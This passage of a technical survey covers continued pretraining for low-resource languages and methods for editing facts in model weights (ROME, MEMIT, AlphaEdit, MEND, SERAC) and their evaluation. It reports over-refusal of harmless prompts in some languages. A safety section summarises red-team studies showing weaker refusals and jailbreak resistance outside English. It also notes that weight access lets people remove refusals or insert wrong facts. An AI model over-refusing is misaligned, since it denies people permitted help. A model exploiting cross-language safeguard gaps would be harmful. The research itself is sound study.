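Continued pretraining can make a model worse at understanding the language it is learning. Arakelyan and colleagues trained a Gemma 4 model on 10 billion tokens, mostly Armenian news. It became more fluent, but its accuracy on the Armenian version of Belebele fell from 61.9% to 40.7%. This happened even though a fifth of the training text was English, a standard protection against forgetting. They then lowered the learning rate and replaced some of the news (6% of the training mixture) with mathematics and science problems, most translated into Armenian.

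| Belebele accuracy in Armenian (originally 61.9%) | Higher learning rate | Lower learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| News | 40.7% | 55.0% |
| News with mathematics and science | 59.0% | 71.6% |

To check the translations, Arakelyan and colleagues had another model solve the Armenian problems and compared its answers with the originals. Two native speakers also judged 299 of 300 sampled problems valid. Each figure in the table comes from a single training run. The benefit could come as much from the question-and-answer format as from the science. The released model has had no safety tuning, and they warn against giving it to the public as it is.

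Ahuja and Blevins (2026), in *Specializing Without Forgetting*, looked for the layers responsible for this kind of loss. They trained gemma-3-4b on 25 billion tokens in 32 languages from the Slavic, Germanic, Indic, Austronesian and Romance families. The model got much better at predicting text in these languages, but its average accuracy on Belebele fell from 69.9% to 60.2%. They then restored the original weights in six of the model's 34 layers at a time. Layers are numbered here from 0.

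| Layers restored | Change in comprehension (percentage points) | Change in translation score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 10 | +4.1 | +0.8 |
| 10 to 15 | +5.9 | −3.5 |
| 27 to 32 | +0.4 | −18.5 |

Earlier research suggests this happens because the middle layers process meaning in a form that is similar across languages, while the late layers turn that meaning into words of a particular language. Training on new text disturbs the middle layers, which hurts comprehension, but it also changes the late layers in ways that translation needs.

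Freezing layers 10 to 15 during training also worked for comprehension. When Ahuja and Blevins trained a separate model for each language family with those layers frozen, the models averaged 71.1%, slightly above the original model's score. Freezing layers 5 to 10 did not improve translation on average. The single model trained on all 32 languages translated better than the separate ones (53.7 against 44.1), but those runs used different training schedules, so the number of languages may not be the only cause.

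The benefits also spread unevenly to related languages outside the training data. The model trained on all 32 languages became much better at translating these languages into English (from 31.8 to 51.3) but hardly better at translating English into them (from 34.4 to 34.6). A hospital that tested only whether its model understood Somali could therefore fail to notice that the model wrote it badly.

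### Rewarding meaning instead of exact wording

Supervised training on a small corpus pushes a model towards the exact words of each example. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*, rewarded meaning instead. They gave Qwen3-4B a short supervised introduction to Tibetan with 5,000 examples. It then wrote eight answers to each further prompt, and training raised the probability of those that scored above the group's average. The score was

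reward = 1.5 × similarity + language check

A separate model turns the answer and a reference answer into vectors and measures their similarity, which counts as zero below a threshold. The language check is 1 if the answer is entirely in the right script and 0 otherwise. Without this check, answers often mixed Tibetan with Chinese.

| | Supervised training | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
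| Translation: overlap with reference (BLEU) | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Translation: preferred by GPT-5.2 | 59.2% | 33.5% |
| Translation: Chinese reading score afterwards | 41.8 | 47.0 |
| Headlines: preferred by GPT-5.2 | 35.1% | 51.2% |
| Headlines: Chinese reading score afterwards | 44.2 | 45.1 |

The model trained with reinforcement learning kept more of its Chinese but translated less well. It did better at writing headlines, where many answers can be good. The title's "without alignment tax" goes further than this comparison supports, because without the original model's Chinese score, the comparison can show only that the model forgot less, not that it forgot nothing.

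It is also unclear whether rewarding meaning made the difference. The supervised run used a learning rate 40 times higher and made three passes through its data instead of one. The two methods scale their updates differently, so the rates aren't directly comparable, but the Armenian results show how much a lower rate can do by itself. Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that forgetting increases with distance from the original model suggests the same. A fairer test would compare the two methods at equal translation quality.

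### Safeguards learned mainly in English

The Chichewa specialist lost some of its safeguards along with its other languages. On ToxiGen, an English toxicity test where higher is better, the 4-billion-parameter model fell from 81.5 to 42.5, then recovered to 77.6 after merging. On RealToxicityPrompts, where lower is better, its score rose from 0.35 to 4.79, then fell to 1.44 after merging, still about four times the original. Zamir and colleagues ran these safety tests only in English, and they say merging alone probably can't guarantee safety in other languages. They recommend creating safety data with speakers of each language and using separate filter models for each language or small group of related languages.

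A safeguard that works in English can fail badly in other languages. *LSR* (2026) tested models on matched harmful prompts in English and four West African languages. Refusals fell from about 90% in English to between 35% and 55% in the others. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), which relied on human ratings, found a smaller gap. Safeguards were only slightly weaker overall outside English, and weakest against jailbreaks.

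A model can recognise a request as harmful even in a language where it rarely refuses. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) found that a simple test on the model's internal activations could often still separate harmful requests from harmless ones in such languages. The signal was weaker there, and it often failed to trigger a refusal.

A low rate of harmful answers can also mean that the model didn't understand the questions. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026), four models of 3 to 14 billion parameters gave harmful answers 64.3% of the time in English and 52.7% in four languages with less available text. But the models could work out the goal of 99.2% of the English requests and only 10% to 48% of the others. Refusals made up 70% of their non-harmful answers in English and between 23% and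 61% in six other languages, and many of the rest were unusable text. In larger models, refusal was still the most common reason for a non-harmful answer in every language. Teaching a small model a language such as Somali may therefore lead it to give more harmful answers in that language.

Over-refusal varies by language too. *IndicSafe* (2026) found that a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model refused 61.6% of harmless prompts in Punjabi, while several Qwen and Llama models refused about 22% to 33% in most South Asian languages.

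### Aligning harmful requests with English by editing weights

If a model recognises harm in Bengali but doesn't act on it, a small change to the weights might make it do so. Liang, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*, calculate such a change directly, without gradient descent. They first look in the feed-forward blocks for "safety neurons", units whose activity differs sharply between harmful and harmless prompts. Simply amplifying the English safety neurons reduced harmful answers in several languages, but the effect varied. Languages with little training text shared fewer of these neurons with English, so amplification did not necessarily correct responses in those languages.

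The edit changes only W, the weights that feed the safety neurons. Let X hold the inputs to those neurons for harmful prompts in the weaker languages, one prompt per row, and let Y hold the neurons' activity for the corresponding English prompts. The gap to close is D = Y − XW. If H holds the inputs for harmless prompts, the method looks for the change ΔW that minimises

‖XΔW − D‖² + γ‖HΔW‖² + λ‖ΔW‖²

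The first term moves harmful requests towards their English pattern, the second keeps harmless requests where they were, and the third keeps the change small. Setting the derivative to zero gives

ΔW = (XᵀX + γHᵀH + λI)⁻¹XᵀD

A final step replaces this change with its best low-rank approximation, much like an adapter, so that it doesn't overfit a small sample. Ranks from 4 to 512 worked about equally well. The formula leaves out the neurons' non-linear function, so the match with English is only approximate.

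Liang and colleagues tested the edit on 313 harmful requests, machine-translated from English into seven languages, and used a classifier to judge the responses. They also compared the edit with MPO, a form of preference tuning that uses English as the standard for other languages.

| Unsafe answers out of 313 | Original | Edited | MPO | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, Japanese | 79 | 34 | 50 | 30 |
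| Llama-3.2-3B, Bengali | 110 | 65 | 91 | 58 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Hebrew | 39 | 46 | 36 | 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Japanese | 39 | 9 | 8 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Bengali | 98 | 60 | 25 | 11 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Hebrew | 48 | 24 | 17 | 11 |

The edit helped in most cases, and combining it with MPO usually helped more. But results in Hebrew got slightly worse on both Llama models tested, and the edited Qwen model still gave unsafe answers to 19% of the Bengali requests. Scores for arithmetic and general knowledge mostly changed little. The calculation is sensitive to its examples. When one of two sets of examples was left out, the edit raised Llama-3.2-1B's rate of unsafe answers from 28% to 69% and left the model unable to do arithmetic.

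The main results include no test of over-refusal, so some of the improvement could come from the model refusing more requests of every kind. The classifier also counts garbled answers as safe, which matters most in the languages the edit is meant for.

### A model built in Korea is not automatically safer in Korean

Another option is to choose a model from a developer in the region, who presumably knows the language and its risks better. Lee and colleagues tested 14 models, four of them Korean, with their national-security attacks. Three of the Korean models (HyperCLOVA X, Kanana 2 and K-EXAONE) were among the riskier ones, along with DeepSeek V3.2 and Mistral Large 3. The fourth, Solar Open, was in the middle with GPT-5.2, and two Claude models had the lowest risk. The testers had refined their attacks against American models, which should, if anything, have favoured the Korean ones.

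Most models, including the three riskier Korean ones, gave less harmful answers in Korean than in English. For attacks that didn't depend on a particular country, the average difference was about 10 points on a 100-point risk scale, probably partly because tricks refined in English worked less well once translated. When Lee and colleagues asked for the harmful content directly, the average difference almost disappeared. The five open-weight models from outside Korea complied 6 points more often in Korean, while the closed American models still complied 4.5 points less often.

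Some models were also too cautious in Korean, refusing up to twice as many harmless prompts as in English. The Korean developers' models differed from one another. On direct requests, HyperCLOVA X complied 15 points less often in Korean than in English, while K-EXAONE and Solar Open complied at almost the same rate in both languages.

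## Editing facts in a model's weights

The hospital's model still gives the old dose for one drug. Editing methods are meant to correct single-fact errors like this.

Most of these methods treat a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Michael Jordan", "plays the sport of" and "basketball". An edit keeps the subject and the relation and replaces the object. If the new object is "baseball", the model should give that answer when asked which sport Jordan plays, even if the question is rephrased, and should still answer "basketball" for Magic Johnson. The hard part is preserving facts about similar subjects, because a crude edit can make the model answer "baseball" for every athlete.

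The dominant datasets in the field are zsRE and CounterFact. zsRE contains facts in the form of questions, such as the year in which the Panzer 58 tank entered service, and pairs each with an unrelated question to test locality. CounterFact has 21,919 false statements, for example that the Space Needle is in Paris. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) built it in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* so that the model could not already have learned the new answer in pretraining. It tests locality on neighbours, which are subjects that share the original answer, such as other places in Seattle. CounterFact counts an edit as successful if the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one. zsRE is stricter and requires the new answer to be the most likely of all.

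A maximum daily dose fits this format if it is one number for one drug. If the dose depends on age or kidney function, the hospital would have to break it into several facts.

### Where a model recalls a fact

Meng and colleagues developed causal tracing to find out which parts of a model supply a fact. They ran GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers, in three ways on each prompt. One prompt was "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle". In the clean run, they recorded the internal vector for every token at every layer. In the corrupted run, they added random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" before the first layer, so the model lost most of its information about the subject. They then repeated the corrupted run but restored the clean vector at one token and one layer and let the model continue. If the probability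 of "Seattle" recovered, that vector carried information needed to predict it.

Across 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL got right, the correct answer had an average probability of 27.0% in the clean run and 8.5% in the corrupted run. Restoring a single vector in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 percentage points, nearly half the loss. Restoring vectors at the end of the prompt also worked, as expected, since the model computes its answer there.

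Meng and colleagues then restored only the outputs of feed-forward blocks or only those of attention blocks, ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the end of the subject's name, restoring feed-forward outputs regained up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. They propose that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers add what the model has learned about a subject to the residual stream, and that attention later copies it to the end of the prompt. These results are averages, and some facts follow a different pattern. For the location of Mitsubishi Electric's headquarters, the word "Mitsubishi" mattered rather than "Electric", the last word of the name.

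### A layer as a store of keys and values

A feed-forward block expands its input vector and applies a non-linear function. Researchers call the resulting vector the key, k. The block's second weight matrix, W, turns the key into a value, v = Wk, which the block adds to the residual stream. In Llama 3 8B, a key has 14,336 numbers and a value has 4,096.

Geva and colleagues proposed in 2021 that these blocks work as memories, with each neuron as a separate entry. Meng and colleagues instead treat the whole matrix as the memory. If the columns of K are all the keys from pretraining and the columns of V are the values that should go with them, then W is the matrix that brings WK as close as possible to V. There are far more keys than dimensions in each key, so W can't match every pair exactly.

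For a fact about the Space Needle, the relevant key is at the last token of the name. A token can't attend to later tokens, so this key can't depend on the words that follow. The same key is therefore used for the tower's city, height and architect, and a new value meant to change the city must leave the other two unchanged.

When Meng and colleagues tried their editing method at every layer, it worked best in the middle layers at the last token of the subject, close to where causal tracing had found the strongest effects. But *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) objects that the best place to change a fact need not be where the model stores it. Tracing identifies the activations that carry a fact during a run, but editing requires weights that can override the fact. These weights may be in a different layer, since every layer adds to the same residual stream and a change in one can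 outweigh what another supplied.

Some of Meng and colleagues' results support the objection. When they fine-tuned a single layer of GPT-2 XL, layer 1 worked best, whereas their method edits layer 18. In the larger GPT-J, fine-tuning worked best at layer 21, and their method edits layer 5. The best layer thus depends on the editing method as well as on the fact. Their method also edits the same layer for every fact in a given model, so tracing is used to choose a region of the model, not to locate each fact.

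### The ROME update

Meng and colleagues' method is Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). To make a model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME first puts the name after a set of short random texts and averages the resulting keys to get k. With the weights frozen, it then optimizes a value vector v by gradient descent to make "Paris" likely. The optimization also penalizes changes in the model's continuations of "The Space Needle is a", so that the model still describes it as a tower.

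The last step is to find a change Δ to the weights that stores the new pair and disturbs the old ones as little as possible:

minimise ‖(W + Δ)K − V‖² subject to (W + Δ)k = v

W already fits the old pairs as well as any matrix can, so the change raises the squared error by exactly ‖ΔK‖². Let C = KKᵀ, the second-moment matrix of the existing keys, which records how strongly they point in each direction. One row d of Δ then adds dCdᵀ to the error, and it has to satisfy dk = r, where r is the matching entry of the gap v − Wk. At the minimum, the gradient of dCdᵀ must be a multiple of the gradient of dk, which makes d a multiple of (C⁻¹k)ᵀ. The condition dk = r fixes the multiple, and stacking the rows gives

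Δ = (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The change Δ is one column multiplied by one row, so it has rank 1, like the smallest low-rank adapter. Nobody has the original keys, so Meng and colleagues estimated C from 100,000 key vectors that the model produced on Wikipedia text. Multiplying C by a constant doesn't change Δ, so only the relative frequency of different directions matters.

A layer with two-number keys and values shows what C does. Suppose W is the identity matrix, and the keys from pretraining were four copies of (1, 0) and one of (0, 1). Then C = diag(4, 1). The key k = (1, 1) currently returns (1, 1), and the edit should change this to v = (1, 3).

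- The gap v − Wk is (0, 2).
- C⁻¹k is (0.25, 1).
- kᵀC⁻¹k is 0.25 + 1 = 1.25.
- The first row of Δ is zero, and the second is 2 × (0.25, 1) / 1.25 = (0.4, 1.6).

The edit changes the second row of W from (0, 1) to (0.4, 2.6), so k now returns (1, 3), as required. The output for the common key (1, 0) shifts by 0.4, from (1, 0) to (1, 0.4). The output for the rare key (0, 1) shifts by 1.6, from (0, 1) to (0, 2.6). If C were the identity matrix, the edit would add (1, 1) to the second row, and both outputs would shift by 1. Counting the common key four times, the total squared shift is 3.2 with the correct C and 5 with the identity matrix.

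The edit stores the new fact exactly but makes the old ones less accurate, and the formula only determines how that error is spread among them. A real layer has thousands of dimensions instead of two, so an edit usually has much less effect on any one other key.

Meng and colleagues made one edit at a time to GPT-2 XL, using 7,500 CounterFact records:

| Method | Prefers the new answer | Same, when rephrased | Neighbours still correct |
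|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on each weight's change | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Ordinary fine-tuning spread the new answer to most of the neighbours. Limiting the change protected them, but the model then failed to give the new answer to about half the rephrasings. ROME did well on both neighbours and rephrasings. Fifteen volunteers compared texts from models edited with ROME and with limited fine-tuning. They were 1.8 times as likely to judge ROME's text more consistent with the new fact, but they found it somewhat less fluent.

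ROME has limits that matter to a hospital. Edits work in only one direction. Placing the Space Needle in Paris does not change the model's answer when someone asks for Seattle's most famous landmark, and changing that answer requires a separate edit. An edited model also invents details to fit the new fact. After an edit changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that he had invented the first vaccine.

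### Thousands of facts at once

Repeating ROME for each new fact soon breaks the model. On GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, it worked for about ten edits and was getting worse by 32. Every edit protects the keys from ordinary text but takes no account of earlier edits. MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, solves for all the new facts together. Let K₁ hold the new keys, V₁ their target values, and K₀ and V₀ the old pairs. MEMIT looks for the change that minimises

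‖(W + Δ)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖(W + Δ)K₀ − V₀‖²

Setting the derivative to zero, and again using the fact that W already fits the old pairs as well as possible, gives

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

where R = V₁ − WK₁ contains the gaps and C₀ = K₀K₀ᵀ. The multilingual safety edit of Liang and colleagues has the same form. In practice, C₀ is λ times the average of kkᵀ over a sample of Wikipedia text, and λ, typically about 15,000, sets how much the old facts count.

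Unlike ROME, which stores the new value exactly, MEMIT finds the best compromise between the new fact and the old ones. In the two-number example with C₀ = diag(4, 1), MEMIT changes the second row by (0.22, 0.89), so the key k returns (1, 2.11) instead of the target (1, 3). Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization*, show that a single MEMIT edit closes a share E/(1 + E) of the gap between the old and new values, where E = kᵀC₀⁻¹k. In the example, E is 1.25, so the edit closes 56% of the gap. A key that points in common directions has a small E, which makes its fact harder to change. Raising λ protects old facts better but weakens every edit.

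MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J). For each fact, it first finds the vector that the residual stream should contain after layer 8. Layer 3 then supplies a sixth of the difference between this vector and the current one, layer 4 supplies a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest. MEMIT recalculates the keys after each step because a change in one layer alters the inputs to the next. In tests, using more layers improved both the edits and the answers about neighbours.

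Meng and colleagues made 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J:

| Method | Prefers the new answer | Same, when rephrased | Neighbours still correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 15.2% | 17.7% | 83.5% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 99.4% | 77.0% | 46.9% |
| ROME, one edit after another | 50.2% | 50.4% | 50.2% |
| MEMIT | 98.9% | 88.6% | 73.7% |

After the ROME edits, the model scored near 50% on all three tests, as it would by choosing randomly between the old and new answers, so the edits had in effect destroyed it. The fine-tuned model mostly repeated itself. The model edited with MEMIT produced text about as varied as the original's.

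They also tried two more practical uses. After they edited the results of the November 2022 US elections into GPT-J, it preferred the right answer for every edited prompt and for 94% of the rephrasings. Editing in the constellations of 289 stars raised its accuracy on those facts from 53% to 86%.

### Keeping edits away from preserved keys

Both terms in MEMIT's objective compete, and with many edits the new facts can win at the expense of the old. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, remove the competition by allowing only changes that have no effect on a chosen set of keys. The null space of those keys consists of the directions in which none of them has any component. To find it, AlphaEdit calculates the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ, keeps those with an eigenvalue of zero as the columns of a matrix U, and sets P = UUᵀ. Multiplying a vector by P removes everything except its part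 in the null space, so PK₀ = 0. Whatever Δ is,

(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

The preserved keys return exactly what they did before, and the objective no longer needs a term for them. It has one term for the new facts, one for the keys of earlier edits, K_p, and one to keep the change small:

‖(W + ΔP)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖ΔPK_p‖² + ‖ΔP‖²

The change to the weights is then

ΔP = RK₁ᵀP(K_pK_pᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹

In the two-number example with C = diag(4, 1), the old keys span both directions, so P is zero and AlphaEdit can't change anything. If the rare key had never occurred, C would be diag(4, 0), and P would keep only the second number of each key. The edit would add (0, 1) to the second row of the weights. The common key (1, 0) would still return (1, 0), and k would return (1, 2), which is short of the target because AlphaEdit penalizes large changes.

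Eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero in a real model, so AlphaEdit treats every eigenvalue below 0.01 as zero, which makes its guarantee approximate. The guarantee also covers only the keys sampled from about 100,000 Wikipedia facts. Fang and colleagues made 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B in batches of 100. The edited model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one 98.9% of the time, against 65.7% for MEMIT. But its accuracy on neighbouring facts fell from 89.5% to 67.9%, so the guarantee evidently left many related facts unprotected. With MEMIT, it fell to 51.6%. On GPT-J, MEMIT's edits succeeded almost as often as AlphaEdit's (98.6% against 99.8%), so the size of AlphaEdit's advantage depends heavily on the model.

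Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, obtained nearly the same success rates at 2,000 edits. At 5,000, the rate had fallen to 48 or 49% on all four models they tested, again about chance. By 10,000 edits, one model had recovered to 69% and another to 98%. They can't say whether the recovery is real. Lost knowledge would not be expected to return by itself, so some of the dip may be measurement error. AlphaEdit also failed on small Phi-3 and Gemma 2 models. Gemma 2 rescales the output of each feed-forward block before adding it to the stream, which may break the method's assumption that the effect of a change in W reaches the stream unchanged.

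The order of the calculations may matter more than the number of edits. In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that MEMIT and AlphaEdit both broke down on Llama 3 8B after about 2,000 edits in sequence, whereas 10,000 edits in a single batch still worked. They derive a sequential update that gives the same weights as the batch, apart from rounding errors. It amounts to keeping two running sums:

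A = C₀ + Σ kᵢkᵢᵀ and B = Σ rᵢkᵢᵀ

where each gap rᵢ is measured against the original weights. After any number of edits, the total change is BA⁻¹. The sums stay the same size however many facts the hospital adds, so it would not have to store every old key.

The same analysis connects the three methods through an objective that weights the new facts by λ₁ and the old ones by λ₂. MEMIT uses finite values of both. Letting λ₁ grow without limit gives ROME's exact edit, and letting λ₂ grow without limit confines the change to the null space, as AlphaEdit does.

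### Training a network to make edits

*Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) introduces MEND, which trains small networks to turn the gradient from fine-tuning on a single fact into a more precise edit.

Size is the obvious obstacle. In Llama 3 8B, W has 58.7 million entries, and so does its gradient, which makes it impractical as the input to a small network. But for a single token, the gradient has a simple form:

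gradient = δkᵀ

Here k is the vector that W receives, and δ measures how the loss changes with each number in W's output. Together they have 18,432 numbers. MEND's networks transform k and δ into two new vectors. The edit for one token is a scaled product of these vectors, so it has rank 1, like a ROME edit, but MEND learns its directions from examples instead of calculating them from C. For several tokens, MEND adds up the products.

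Training the networks requires many example edits. *Evaluating and Understanding Model Editing for Medical Vision Language Models* (2026), which applies MEND to models that interpret medical images, describes the procedure. For each example, the software calculates the gradient, applies the edit that the networks produce, and tests the result. The loss falls when the model gives the corrected answer and rises when its predictions on three unrelated inputs change. After training, a new edit takes one forward and one backward pass through the model.

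Mitchell and colleagues report that training takes less than a day on one GPU, even for models with more than 10 billion parameters. In Meng and colleagues' comparison on GPT-2 XL, each edit after training took about a tenth of a second, compared with 2 seconds for ROME.

The quality of the edits depended strongly on the training examples. In that comparison, the standard version of MEND succeeded on 75.9% of zsRE edits, and a version trained on zsRE succeeded on 99.4%. Training on CounterFact raised success on rephrased prompts from 65.4% to 97.0%, but accuracy on neighbours fell from 37.9% to 5.5% because the trained networks inserted the new answer almost everywhere.

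MEND also handled large numbers of edits badly. On GPT-J, its success declined quickly from about six simultaneous edits, and making 10,000 at once had almost no effect. Newer editors do much better. In *More Edits, More Stable*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) made 20,000 edits to Llama 3 8B with RLEdit, which uses a trained network, and UltraEdit, which calculates the update with a formula. Both first standardise the keys and gradients by subtracting a running average and dividing by a running standard deviation. Performance collapsed without this step, but when it was included, earlier edits made later ones work better because each batch improved the running estimates.

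### Keeping corrections outside the weights

SERAC, which Mitchell and others introduced in 2022, leaves the model unchanged and stores corrections as text in a separate memory. A classifier compares each incoming question with the stored corrections. If one applies, a small second model answers the question using the correction. Otherwise, the original model answers. Answers to unrelated questions can change only if the classifier wrongly matches those questions to a correction. The original experiments used up to 75 edits.

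GRACE (2023) stores corrections in a memory attached to one of the model's layers. Each entry pairs an internal vector with a replacement for the layer's output. When a new input produces a vector close enough to a stored one, the layer uses the replacement. GRACE can hold thousands of successive corrections, but a correction applies to a rephrased question only if the question's vector is close enough to the stored one. WISE (2024) aims to make edits both reliable and general by adding a second memory beside the model's original one and splitting the corrections into groups that don't conflict.

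Methods of this kind preserve unrelated answers well. However, Liu and colleagues note in their paper on geometry-aware editing that the extra parts increase the computing resources needed to run the model, and that these methods scale poorly to large numbers of edits.

### Data, time, memory and access

| | Calculated edits (ROME, MEMIT, AlphaEdit) | Trained editor (MEND) | Separate memory (SERAC, GRACE, WISE) |
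|---|---|---|---|
| Data besides the new facts | Ordinary text, to estimate C once for each model | Many example edits and unrelated questions | For SERAC, examples to train the classifier and second model |
| Time for 10,000 edits to GPT-J | 7.4 hours (MEMIT) or 12.3 hours (ROME) | 98 seconds, after up to a day of training | Not in this comparison |
| Size of the model afterwards | Unchanged | Unchanged | Larger by the added memory and any extra networks |
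| Access needed | Weights and internal activations | Weights and gradients | Only questions and answers for SERAC; internal activations for GRACE and WISE |

The times come from Meng and colleagues' 2022 MEMIT experiments, in which fine-tuning took 29 minutes. MEND was fast, but its 10,000 edits barely changed the model. Finding the target vectors one after another took 6.5 of MEMIT's 7.4 hours, and several processors could share that work. *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) reports similar times for MEMIT, about 9 hours on GPT-J and 3.6 hours on a LLaMA model at lower precision. After preparation, any of these methods can make a single correction in seconds.

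Calculated edits also need some working memory. For one layer of Llama 3 8B, the matrix C has 14,336 × 14,336 entries, which take up 0.8 GB at 32 bits each. AlphaEdit changes five layers of that model, so it needs about 4 GB for these matrices. Fang and colleagues ran their experiments on a single 48 GB processor, which a hospital could afford.

Lack of access to a model's weights rules out more options than cost does. A hospital that rents a closed model can't edit its weights, but it could build something like SERAC around the provider's service, or simply use retrieval. With an open-weight model, it could use any of these methods to correct the dose, though success on CounterFact is weak evidence of performance in more realistic tests. Access to the weights also lets people change a model's toxicity or refusal behavior, or insert a wrong dose as easily as a correct one.

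## How reliable edits are, and how they are detected and undone

Most published scores for model editing come from a test that gives the model part of the answer. Suppose an edit should make a model answer "Horacio Coppola" when someone asks whom the photographer Grete Stern married. The test software checks whether the model's most likely first token matches the first token of that name. Whatever the model predicted, the software then adds the correct token to the text and checks the next one. Researchers call this teacher forcing. A model that would have named someone else can still get credit for "Coppola" because the software has already supplied "Horacio". The software also stops at the end of the correct answer, so anything the model would have written afterwards doesn't count.

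Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, give an idea of how much teacher forcing helps. They selected questions from the zsRE dataset that an unedited Llama 3 8B answered wrongly. Under teacher forcing, the model still got 37.6% of the answer tokens right, although it got none of the answers completely right.

### Letting the model write its own answer

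Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, tested edits on questions closer to the ones people ask. Their set, QAEdit, has 19,249 questions from three widely used general-knowledge collections, and they edited only the answers that a model had got wrong. In their realistic test, the prompt includes an ordinary instruction, the model writes its own answer and decides when to stop, and a second language model judges the result. These are the scores for Llama 3 8B:

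| Method | One edit, teacher forcing | One edit, realistic test | 1,000 edits in a row, realistic test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 100.0% | 56.0% | 22.9% |
| ROME | 98.7% | 69.1% | 0.1% |
| MEMIT | 96.7% | 64.9% | 0.0% |
| GRACE | 99.9% | 1.8% | 2.2% |
| WISE | 91.0% | 12.1% | 7.2% |

Across three models, average success with single edits fell from about 96% to 39%. ROME, MEMIT and fine-tuning kept more than half of their edits on every model, but the two methods that store corrections in an added memory lost most of theirs.

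Teacher forcing turned out to be a smaller problem than deciding for the model when to stop. In a controlled comparison with ROME, letting the model write its own tokens lowered the score from 93% to 85%. Letting it decide when to stop lowered the judge's score from 78% to 56%. Edited models often gave the right answer and then kept repeating it or added something false. Some of these failures are therefore failures to stop, and the new fact may well be in the weights. False additions are more dangerous than repetition, since a doctor who reads the right dose followed by a wrong one could harm a patient.

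When Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits one at a time, the average success rate across methods and models was about 9%. Fine-tuning did best, at 23% to 53%, but preserved at most a fifth of the unrelated answers. MEMIT worked better when it made all 1,000 edits in one batch, though its success rate stayed below 30%.

### "Is" and "is not"

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, suspected that many edits create only an association between two names. One of their edits changes the native language of Danielle Darrieux, a French actress, from French to English. The edited model should complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English", and should not do so when the sentence ends in "is not". They made 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B with each of nine methods, all relatives of MEMIT. MEMIT's own results were typical:

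| Dataset | New answer after "is" | New answer after "is not" |
|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 98.2% | 69.4% |
| zsRE | 95.5% | 87.0% |
| MQuAKE | 96.7% | 60.0% |
| Wiki-Counterfact | 77.5% | 6.2% |

Such failures are likely because these edits act at the last token of the subject's name, before the model reaches "is" or "is not". They add the same push towards "English" in both sentences, and only later layers can cancel it.

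On Wiki-Counterfact, models edited with the nine methods gave the new answer after "is not" only 4% to 8% of the time, so the paper goes too far in concluding that all nine methods collapse on all four datasets. The main results also don't include how often an unedited model completes "is not" with the answer it gives after "is", so part of the failure may be a general weakness with negation.

A second test from the same paper, whose result is harder to dismiss, puts the new fact into a statement and asks the model whether the statement is true. According to the edits, every statement was true. After MEMIT edits to Qwen2.5 7B, the model gave the new CounterFact answer 93.4% of the time when completing a sentence, but accepted only 37.3% of the statements as true.

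### Unrelated answers that were never right

Locality scores have a different flaw, which is that they usually compare the edited model's answers with the dataset's, though they are meant to measure whether the model's own answers have changed. Liu and colleagues (2026) found that the dataset's answer matched Llama 3 8B's answer before any edit on only 33% of zsRE's locality questions.

They then made 2,000 MEMIT edits while varying λ, the setting that protects old facts, by a factor of 10,000. On CounterFact, the usual locality score fell only from 89.7% with the strongest protection to 87.1% with the weakest. Their alternative score, which measures how often the model's most likely next token is the same before and after the edit, fell from 95.4% to 74.1%. On zsRE, the usual score was higher after the least protected edits (42.9%) than before any editing (38.5%), even though the most likely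 token stayed the same on only 29.4% of the questions.

AlphaEdit and MEMIT have nearly equal locality on CounterFact by the usual score, but AlphaEdit changed the most likely token on 29% of the unrelated prompts and MEMIT on 23%. This new measure is also imperfect because it covers only the first token of the response, and a model that begins with "The" instead of a name may still give the same answer.

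### Consequences that don't follow

Editing a fact in a model rarely updates the other facts that follow from it. Researchers call these further updates ripple effects. For example, if the maximum daily dose of a drug falls from 4 g to 3 g, a patient may take only six 500 mg tablets a day instead of eight. To give the new number, a model must combine the edited dose with the size of a tablet.

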